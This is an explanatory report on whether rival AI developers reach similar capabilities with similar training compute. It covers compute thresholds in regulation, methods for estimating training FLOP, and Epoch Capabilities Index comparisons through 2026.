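# Capability "waves" in frontier AI models: whether similar training compute gives similar capabilities across developers, and what follows for rising regulatory thresholds

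## The claim that frontier models arrive in waves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or 38 followed by 24 zeros.

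Governments began to use training compute in AI rules in 2023. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer has legal duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one at 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much. President Trump has since revoked Biden's order.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that developers of notable and frontier models increased their training compute four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a fixed threshold that only the largest training run crosses in one year will cover fairly ordinary models a few years later. One response is to raise the threshold as models grow. The case for doing so relies on the claim that frontier models arrive in waves, with rival developers reaching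 about the same capability in the same period using about the same training compute.

### Hashim's version of the claim

This form of the observation comes from *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article by Shakeel Hashim published on 24 October 2024 in Transformer, the publication on AI politics that he edits. Hashim was defending compute thresholds after they had come under criticism. That July, Hooker (2024) had asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* whether a model's risk really changes at a particular amount of compute. Less than four weeks before Hashim's article, California governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which used training compute as one criterion for which models it covered. Newsom had questioned whether cost and computation were the right basis for regulation at all.

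Hashim is concerned with "anticipated" risks, which are dangers from capabilities that models lack today but may soon gain, such as the ability to give an amateur real help in building a biological weapon. Those capabilities should appear first in the most capable models, and the most capable language models had so far been the ones trained with the most compute. A regulator who tests every model trained with unprecedented compute should therefore detect the danger early. To argue that this is practical, Hashim writes that "frontier models tend to emerge in capability 'waves'" and gives one example. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Meta's Llama 3.1 had, by Hashim's account, "roughly equivalent capabilities" and used similar amounts of training compute.

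That example is the only evidence Hashim offers for waves. The article includes no compute figures or test scores for the four models, and measurements would be needed to tell whether they match.

A week later Transformer listed the models expected in the next wave, including Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemini 2.0 and an OpenAI model code-named Orion. It also relayed a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI would release nothing called GPT-5 that year. By mid-November Transformer was relaying press reports that companies were getting less from larger training runs than they had hoped, and that Orion improved on its predecessors by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

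### Three claims in one

Hashim's sentence, together with the use Hashim makes of it, contains three separate claims:

1. Developers that release frontier models in the same period train them with similar amounts of compute.
2. Those models have similar capability.
3. Equal compute gives equal capability, whoever does the training.

Checking whether the models in a wave used similar compute requires an estimate of training compute for each one. Checking whether they have similar capabilities requires scores on a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. Testing whether equal compute gives equal capability requires comparing different developers at the same compute, including developers other than the leading companies and models from more than one year.

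Similar capability can also occur without similar compute, and the reverse. Suppose two companies release equally good models in the same month, but one used five times as much compute as the other. Equal compute would not have given them equal results. Or suppose a newcomer matches the leaders' compute and ends up with a much worse model. Even a perfect wave, with four models at the same compute and the same capability, would form only a single cluster on a graph. A single cluster is not enough to estimate how much capability more compute would add, or what a fifth company would get from the same amount.

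"Similar" and "the same period" also need numerical definitions. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so Hashim's wave is sixteen months long. At growth of four- to fivefold a year, the compute of the largest training runs would rise six- to ninefold in that time. Either the later models fell behind the trend, or "similar" has to cover differences that large. If the later models fell behind, the example shows three companies catching up with OpenAI over more than a year, which is not quite the same as four companies arriving together.

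### What the waves are supposed to justify

Hashim proposes a threshold above GPT-4's training compute and below the amount expected for GPT-5. Developers would have to test every model above it for dangerous capabilities: helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks and, more speculatively, self-replication. If tests found nothing dangerous in models at the GPT-5 level, the regulator would raise the threshold for the next wave. Exceeding the threshold would trigger only testing, and any restrictions would depend on the results.

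All three claims matter for rising thresholds. If developers' training compute clusters, a threshold set in the gap between generations catches all of the new models and none of the old ones, whereas if compute is spread evenly, any threshold splits a generation. If models in the same wave have similar capabilities, finding one harmless is at least some evidence that its rivals are too.

The assumption that equal compute gives equal capability matters most, because raising a threshold exempts models that nobody has tested. Suppose a regulator tests a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, finds nothing worrying and raises the threshold to that amount. Any developer can then train a model with up to 10^26 FLOP without having it tested. This is safe only if nobody can use the same compute to build a much more capable model than the one tested, now or several years later.

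Hashim acknowledges part of this difficulty in a footnote, granting that thresholds might have to come down in the long run because better algorithms let smaller models reach dangerous capabilities. Hashim doesn't pursue the question, because the article is about spotting such capabilities when they first emerge.

### Counting training compute

Compute here means the total number of operations performed, not the number per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has traveled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate. Training Llama 3.1 405B in a week would have required about 200,000 of these chips at that rate, and more in practice, since chips in real training runs work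 well below their rated speed.

A developer can add up its own chips and hours. Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of text it was trained on can use a shorter rule:

C = 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that developers split text into, counting repeats.

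The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations that each parameter takes part in for each token. When the model processes a token, it multiplies some value by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training then works backward through the model, calculating how the prediction error depends on each parameter, so as to adjust it, and on the inputs to each layer, because the layers before it need that result. Each of these two calculations also takes two operations, which brings the total to six.

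Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so for that model:

C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half of the former American one.

The rule is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N has to be the number in use. A bigger obstacle is getting N and D. Meta published both, but most frontier developers keep them secret, so outsiders have to estimate them. The wave claim makes sense only for the largest model released under a given name, because the smaller ones can take far less compute. "Llama 3.1" covers models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained them on roughly equal amounts of text, so by the rule the largest took about fifty times the compute of the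 smallest.

There is no agreed standard for what to include in a model's training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final run of the first and longest stage of training, and Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators do the same. They point out that later adjustments usually took around 1% as much compute as that run, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Under the AI Act's recitals, the total includes compute used for anything a developer does to improve a model before release, including generating synthetic training data. The choice made little difference to the total in 2024, but it matters more now that developers use large amounts of compute in the later stages.

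### From compute to capability

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for successful answers or actions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, even though that stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

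Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first prominent one, OpenAI's o1, appeared a month before Hashim's article. These models rely heavily on inference compute (the compute used to run a finished model), which a count of training compute leaves out. Hashim mentions o1 as a possible problem for thresholds and suggests that regulators could also count reinforcement learning compute, or even inference compute.

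The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have found in past training runs. As training compute increases, loss falls fairly smoothly, but practical abilities improve less smoothly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, the smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

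They also write that compute is directly related to capability for a given model architecture and training algorithm. That condition matters for the wave claim because companies do not all use the same architecture and algorithm, and they guard their methods closely. Scaling laws alone therefore do not show that equal compute gives equal capability whoever does the training.

The condition holds algorithmic efficiency fixed, meaning how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute. This efficiency has been improving fast. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a developer could match an eighteen-month-old model with a quarter of the compute.

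Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Similarly, if one developer needs three times as much compute as another to reach the same capability, the compute factor between them is three. The wave claim implies that this factor stays close to one among the leading developers. A company can also raise a model's capability by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. The new model's compute count does not include the compute used to train the stronger model.

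### Why regulators count compute at all

Compute is still an attractive basis for regulation because developers can calculate it easily and early. Companies plan large training runs in detail, so they can estimate training compute before a run begins and state it exactly before they release the model. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Compute also tracks spending, so a high threshold exempts universities and most startups. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million and for 10^26 at about $70 million, assuming a price they admit is optimistic.

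Alternatives to compute thresholds tend to come too late or cost too much. Nobody can count a model's users before its release. Tests of dangerous capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute, but they can only be run on a trained model, and Hashim argues that running them on every new model would ruin small companies and waste thousands of evaluations on harmless systems. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute is also a better guide to risk than raw compute, but object that it is much harder to measure. They and Hashim reach nearly the same conclusion, that compute should determine which models are examined more closely and the results of that examination should determine what happens to them.

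## How much training compute each developer used

Nearly every public figure for a frontier model's training compute is an outsider's estimate. Many come from Epoch AI, which by mid-2025 had listed 33 models that it believed took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch graded nine of these estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. None of the high-precision estimates was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, three of the four companies in Hashim's example.

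### Estimating compute from outside

Outsiders can estimate training compute (C) most easily when a developer publishes a model's parameter count (N) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D). They can then use the rule C = 6 × N × D, as Epoch did for Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. The estimate is only as accurate as those two inputs, and Epoch graded its estimate for Aramco's Metabrain model low-precision even though it used the same rule.

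When the size and the token count are secret, something may still be known about the chips. Epoch AI describes how it estimates compute from hardware, and with an allowance for chips running below their rated speed the calculation is:

C = number of chips × rated speed of each chip × training time × utilization

Utilization is the share of its rated speed that a chip actually reaches during training. Suppose a developer runs 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 95 days at 34% utilization. Each chip's rated speed is 312 trillion operations a second, and 95 days is about 8.2 million seconds, so:

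C = 25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × (8.2 × 10^6) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is close to Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. If the true utilization were 45%, the same chips would have performed 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Such errors are hard to rule out because Epoch had utilization estimates for only 22 of the models in its study of hardware trends. The rated speed is also uncertain, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. When a developer hasn't disclosed its number format, Epoch generally assumes a 16-bit one if the chips handle it well. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so a wrong guess about the format can make the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

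Epoch can estimate training compute from spending instead of a chip count. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it combined the known cost of training with the price a cloud provider charged for chips. The estimate is less precise when the cost is vague. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch derived a ninefold range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

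For some models, outsiders have none of this information, so Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores, a method it calls imputation. It takes models whose training compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, relating score to compute. For a model whose compute is unknown, it uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score, then takes the median across all the benchmarks. Because training methods improve over time, Epoch fits the curves only to models that use compute at least as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family.

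Epoch tested imputation by withholding known compute figures and estimating them. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The worst miss was DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which scored as well as the curves predict for a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. The test covered models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, including Qwen models. It could not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, for which outsiders most need imputation, because they keep their compute figures secret.

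### Why imputed figures can't test the wave claim

Imputation is a reasonable way to guess which models have crossed a legal threshold, but it can't help establish that similar compute gives similar capability, because it relies on that assumption.

Epoch estimates that Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, not far below its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. But Epoch inferred the figure for Claude 3 Opus from the model's test scores, so the two models' similar scores and compute estimates can't show that similar compute produced similar results. If Anthropic's methods were three times as efficient as those behind the reference models, so that Claude 3 Opus took a third of the compute, the estimate would have been the same. Epoch also says the model is "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4", which would be independent evidence,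 but its list gives no source for this.

Test results also affect some estimates that start from other information. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's figure for GPT-4. Epoch raised this to 1.0 × 10^25, the amount Inflection had reported for the earlier Inflection-2, because the newer model outperformed the older one. The adjustment is small, but it removes a result that would count against the wave claim, in which a developer got better results from less compute.

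Epoch estimates that Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and grades the estimate speculative. It started from its imputed figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supposed that Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of that model, and reasoned that Opus 4 is larger than Sonnet 4.

Epoch recognizes some of these limits. It didn't impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because better algorithms would have made the model's compute look larger than it was. It also doesn't impute figures for reasoning models, because their extra inference compute raises their scores, so its list has no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

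Epoch reviewed every recent release from companies known to have enough hardware, but it looked for lesser-known developers' models partly by checking leaderboards for models that scored as well as those already known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch could therefore miss a poor model from a little-known company that used a lot of compute. The list also excludes, by definition, any strong model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Leaving out both kinds of model makes compute and capability look more closely connected than they are.

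### Hashim's four models

Hashim named families of models. These are Epoch's estimates for the largest model in each that was available when Hashim wrote:

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and training time | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Test scores and hardware details | Low-precision |
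| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |

The highest figure is 2.4 times the lowest, so on these numbers Hashim's statement that the four used similar compute looks fair, but two of the figures are less reliable because they depend on test scores. Epoch imputed the Claude figure from scores, and an error of average size would put the true amount anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The Gemini figure relies partly on scores. The GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 estimates don't use scores, and they differ by a factor of 1.8.

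Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". At the optimistic chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, $30 million would buy about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and at higher prices it would buy less. Amodei's remark supports Hashim's example better than the imputed figure does, although a compute estimate based on it could be several times too high or too low.

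Two of the models in Hashim's example kept up with the growth trend in training compute and, if the Claude estimate is about right, the two later ones had fallen behind it. Epoch AI tested that trend in 2024 by extrapolating from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. At fourfold growth a year, the largest run would have used 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 by that December; at fivefold growth, it would have used 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall inside those ranges. Extending the same two lines to July 2024 gives roughly 1 × 10^26 to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 used between a sixth and two-fifths of that.

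A better test of whether models arrive together would use releases only a few months apart. Epoch's list includes several from May to August 2024: GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25, Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok-2 at 3.0 × 10^25. These estimates are close, but Epoch imputed the first two using models of known compute that included Llama 3.1 405B, so a rival that scored about as well as Llama 3.1 was likely to receive about the same estimate. Among the models from those months with high-precision estimates, Llama 3.1 and Grok-2 are still close, but Nemotron-4 340B used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about half as much as Llama 3.1.

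### The models of 2025

The first model in Epoch's data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as Epoch AI noted in a study of how many models would cross various thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in the same month. The compute estimates for these models and the main ones that followed are much further apart than those for 2024:

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Basis |
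|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision estimate |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Remarks about cost |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, later above 10^26 | Outside estimates that conflict |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Reasoning from earlier Claude models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | Outside estimate |
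| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement |

GPT-4.5 has two entries because Epoch revised its estimate. The mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently an imputed figure, while Epoch's later work puts it above 10^26. If the later figure is right, GPT-4.5 scored worse than the curves predict for its compute, whereas DeepSeek-V2 scored better.

The figures for xAI are also disputed. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and as of July 2026 still described it as the largest known training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says some people have suggested that xAI completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but calls that dubious and reports other estimates nearer 10^26. Outside estimates of xAI's largest run therefore differ by up to a factor of ten, even though the company has said more about its hardware than most.

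GPT-5 broke the pattern of each new flagship model using more training compute than the last. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, because OpenAI had shifted its effort to the stages after pretraining. Epoch expected that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had worked out how to scale up those later stages productively.

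The comparison counts only each model's final training run. Epoch thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because the total includes experiments and OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A regulator who counted experiments might therefore rank the two models in the opposite order.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

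On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published Kaplan's article on measuring capabilities, and its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, posted about training compute on X. This gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that many took far less and that people often overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 covered both the article and the post in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

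McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If Anthropic had counted only pretraining, that might have explained why the totals were low.

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability in recent years to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not slow its own research. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The prediction concerns single training runs, and a company with little total compute could not count on matching Anthropic.

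Anthropic is in a position to know these figures, but it also has a stake in how people read them, because since June 2026 it has been calling for a lower legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its statement would be much more useful if it had included figures for individual models. The word "most" is not very informative, because Anthropic's releases include small models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which may well have taken less than 10^26 FLOP. The informative part of the statement is that some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier, but Anthropic did not name them.

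Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. Nesov thinks Claude Opus 5.5 probably exceeded it too. On this reading, Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than that, and possibly Opus 5.0 did too.

Nesov also revised an earlier guess about the Opus 4 models, and the revision gives an idea of how far wrong a careful outsider can be. Nesov had supposed that such a model used about 650 billion parameters on each token and trained on 120 tokens for each of those parameters. The new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. By the 6 × N × D rule:

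Before: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate fell by a factor of four because Nesov now assumes that Anthropic used half as many chips as previously thought, and ran them with 16-bit numbers at half the speed of 8-bit ones. Nesov chose these inputs to fit Anthropic's statement, so the lower figure doesn't confirm that statement. The new estimate falls within the range Epoch gave for the original Opus 4, a 2025 model that Anthropic's statement doesn't cover.

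Several releases can also share one pretraining run. Nesov suspects that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, is Fable 5.0 with more pretraining added. If so, a count of releases below 10^26 FLOP may count the same run more than once, and a model's compute total depends on whether it includes the compute used to train its predecessor.

Days earlier, on 30 November, David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, had implied a much higher figure. He criticized a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP as about a hundred times below the level of leading frontier models, which would put them at roughly 10^27. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the figure without saying where it came from. 10^27 FLOP is twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 and more than ten times the compute used to train most of the year's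 Claude models. Sacks could still be right about a few unusually large runs whose developers have disclosed nothing, but 10^27 as a general figure for leading models doesn't fit what Anthropic has said about its own. It may fit the next generation better. Nesov guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for a larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January 2027.

### How wide the spread is

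The evidence that developers use similar compute in the same period is strongest for mid-2024, when the high-precision estimates for Llama 3.1, Grok-2 and Nemotron-4 were within about a factor of two of each other. The estimates for February 2025 are much further apart. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 used more than thirteen times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, and neither figure is imputed. The Claude estimate is imprecise, but Grok 3 used 4.6 times as much compute even if the top of Claude's range is correct, and about 42 times as much if the bottom is.

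We have too few figures for 2026 to calculate a spread. If xAI's training runs are still at least as large as Grok 4's, they use more than five times as much compute as those for most Claude models. Anthropic's own releases may differ from one another by as much, since Nesov considers 3 × 10^26 FLOP plausible for Fable 5.0 and Anthropic describes many of the year's models as well below 10^26.

Epoch reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a thirteenfold gap equals more than a year and a half of growth. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered Grok 3 and, by Epoch's later estimate, GPT-4.5, but almost certainly not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though all three were released in February 2025.

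## How close developers' models are in capability

Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 have fairly close scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), even though their training compute differed. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, Grok 3 scores 139.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 141.8. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the least training compute of the three. The significance of a gap of about four points depends on how the index works.

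### How the index works

Epoch combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It can't simply average them, because few models have taken every test and old tests stop being informative once most models score near 100%. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

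expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Epoch estimates all three together from the benchmark results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150:

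1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 0.72

The expected score is 72%. It would be 48% at an ECI of 145 and 25% at 140. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same three models should score 59%, 49% and 39%. A five-point ECI lead can therefore produce a large score gap on one benchmark and a modest gap on another.

Epoch's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals about 26 days of progress at the frontier, and five points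 equal a little over four months.

Epoch fits ECI using only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or compute. Comparing ECI with training compute is therefore circular only if the compute figures are imputed.

Each score has a 90% credible interval, a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. For leading models, the interval is usually two to six points wide. It doesn't account for problems with the approach itself, such as developers training their models to do well on popular benchmarks. It also doesn't account for putting every ability on one scale, a simplification in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper the index is based on.

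### Scores at the top

Three of Hashim's four models have an ECI: 126.2 for GPT-4, 129.0 for Llama 3.1 405B and 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fourth, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, is not on Epoch's list. The three scores are about as close as the index can measure, since the interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, so the two versions of GPT-4 differ by more than the three companies' models do.

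The main releases of late 2025 were also close. The first two columns of figures below come from Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025, and the last from its September 2026 data:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Later ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 150.0 | fixed | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November | 150.3 | 148.8–152.0 | 149.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 | 153.1 |
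| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 149.9 | 146.6–152.6 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December | 152.0 | 149.0–157.0 | 153.3 |

The group's scores span about four points, or three and a half months of progress. Even the intervals for the highest and lowest scores overlap slightly. Epoch refits the index whenever it adds results, and by September 2026 GPT-5.2 had moved narrowly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, so which company appears to have led that winter depends on when Epoch calculated the scores.

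This group leaves out developers whose best models were weaker. The next table uses the September 2026 data for both dates and includes Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies:

| Developer | Best model at end of 2025 | ECI | Best model by 13 August 2026 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
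| xAI | Grok 4 | 146.9 | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 |

At the end of 2025 these developers were 22 points apart, though Meta accounted for more than half of that gap. By August 2026 they were within about seven points of each other, in two groups. Anthropic and OpenAI were at about 162, and the other six were between 155 and 157.5. Google's place in the lower group may reflect its release schedule more than its ability, because Flash is its line of smaller, cheaper models and the list has no larger Gemini model after February.

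OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) puts it at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. A two-point lead corresponds to about seven weeks of progress and is small compared with the uncertainty. In the data from two weeks earlier, the interval for Claude Fable 5 was more than six points wide.

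The Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis builds from its own set of benchmarks, matches ECI on the top two models. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra and Fable 5.1 level at 53. The two indexes differ on whether xAI belongs with the leaders. On 1 September, before a revision that lowered the scores, Artificial Analysis had Fable 5.1 at 66 and both GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6 at 61. On ECI, Grok 4.6 was five points, or more than four months, behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

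### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model to take the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The lag is shorter for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found the previous October. The average gap in score was eight points. Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger, because some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models train more aggressively for benchmarks. Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, describes both lags as fairly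 constant and attributes them mainly to a shortage of compute.

At 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months, not four. Lags in months are hard to measure because models come out at intervals and rarely have exactly the same score. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to handle this. The lag can be measured from the frontier model scoring just above the follower, from the one just below it, or from a smooth line through the frontier. The results can differ widely. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with an ECI of 139.7. It was about one month behind o1, the record holder just above it, but more than four months behind o1-mini, the earlier record holder just below it. Epoch's trend line gives a lag of a little over two months.

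Percentages are a worse way to express the gap between models. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and described it as near parity. In August 2026, Kimi K3's ECI was five points below that of Claude Fable 5. That is a difference of only 3%, but it represents more than four months of progress. A percentage of an ECI score isn't meaningful because Epoch could have set the scale's zero anywhere.

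### Waves or a steady stream

If frontier models arrive in waves, developers' release dates and scores should both cluster, with a gap in scores between waves. If progress is steady, releases should be spread fairly evenly and every developer's models should lie near a single rising line. Epoch's list of releases up to mid-August 2026 allows a rough test.

The first half of 2024 looks most like a wave. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year after its release in March 2023. Between 29 February and 24 July 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral each released at least one model scoring between 126.5 and 130. Hashim was writing three months later, and these releases probably suggested the idea of waves.

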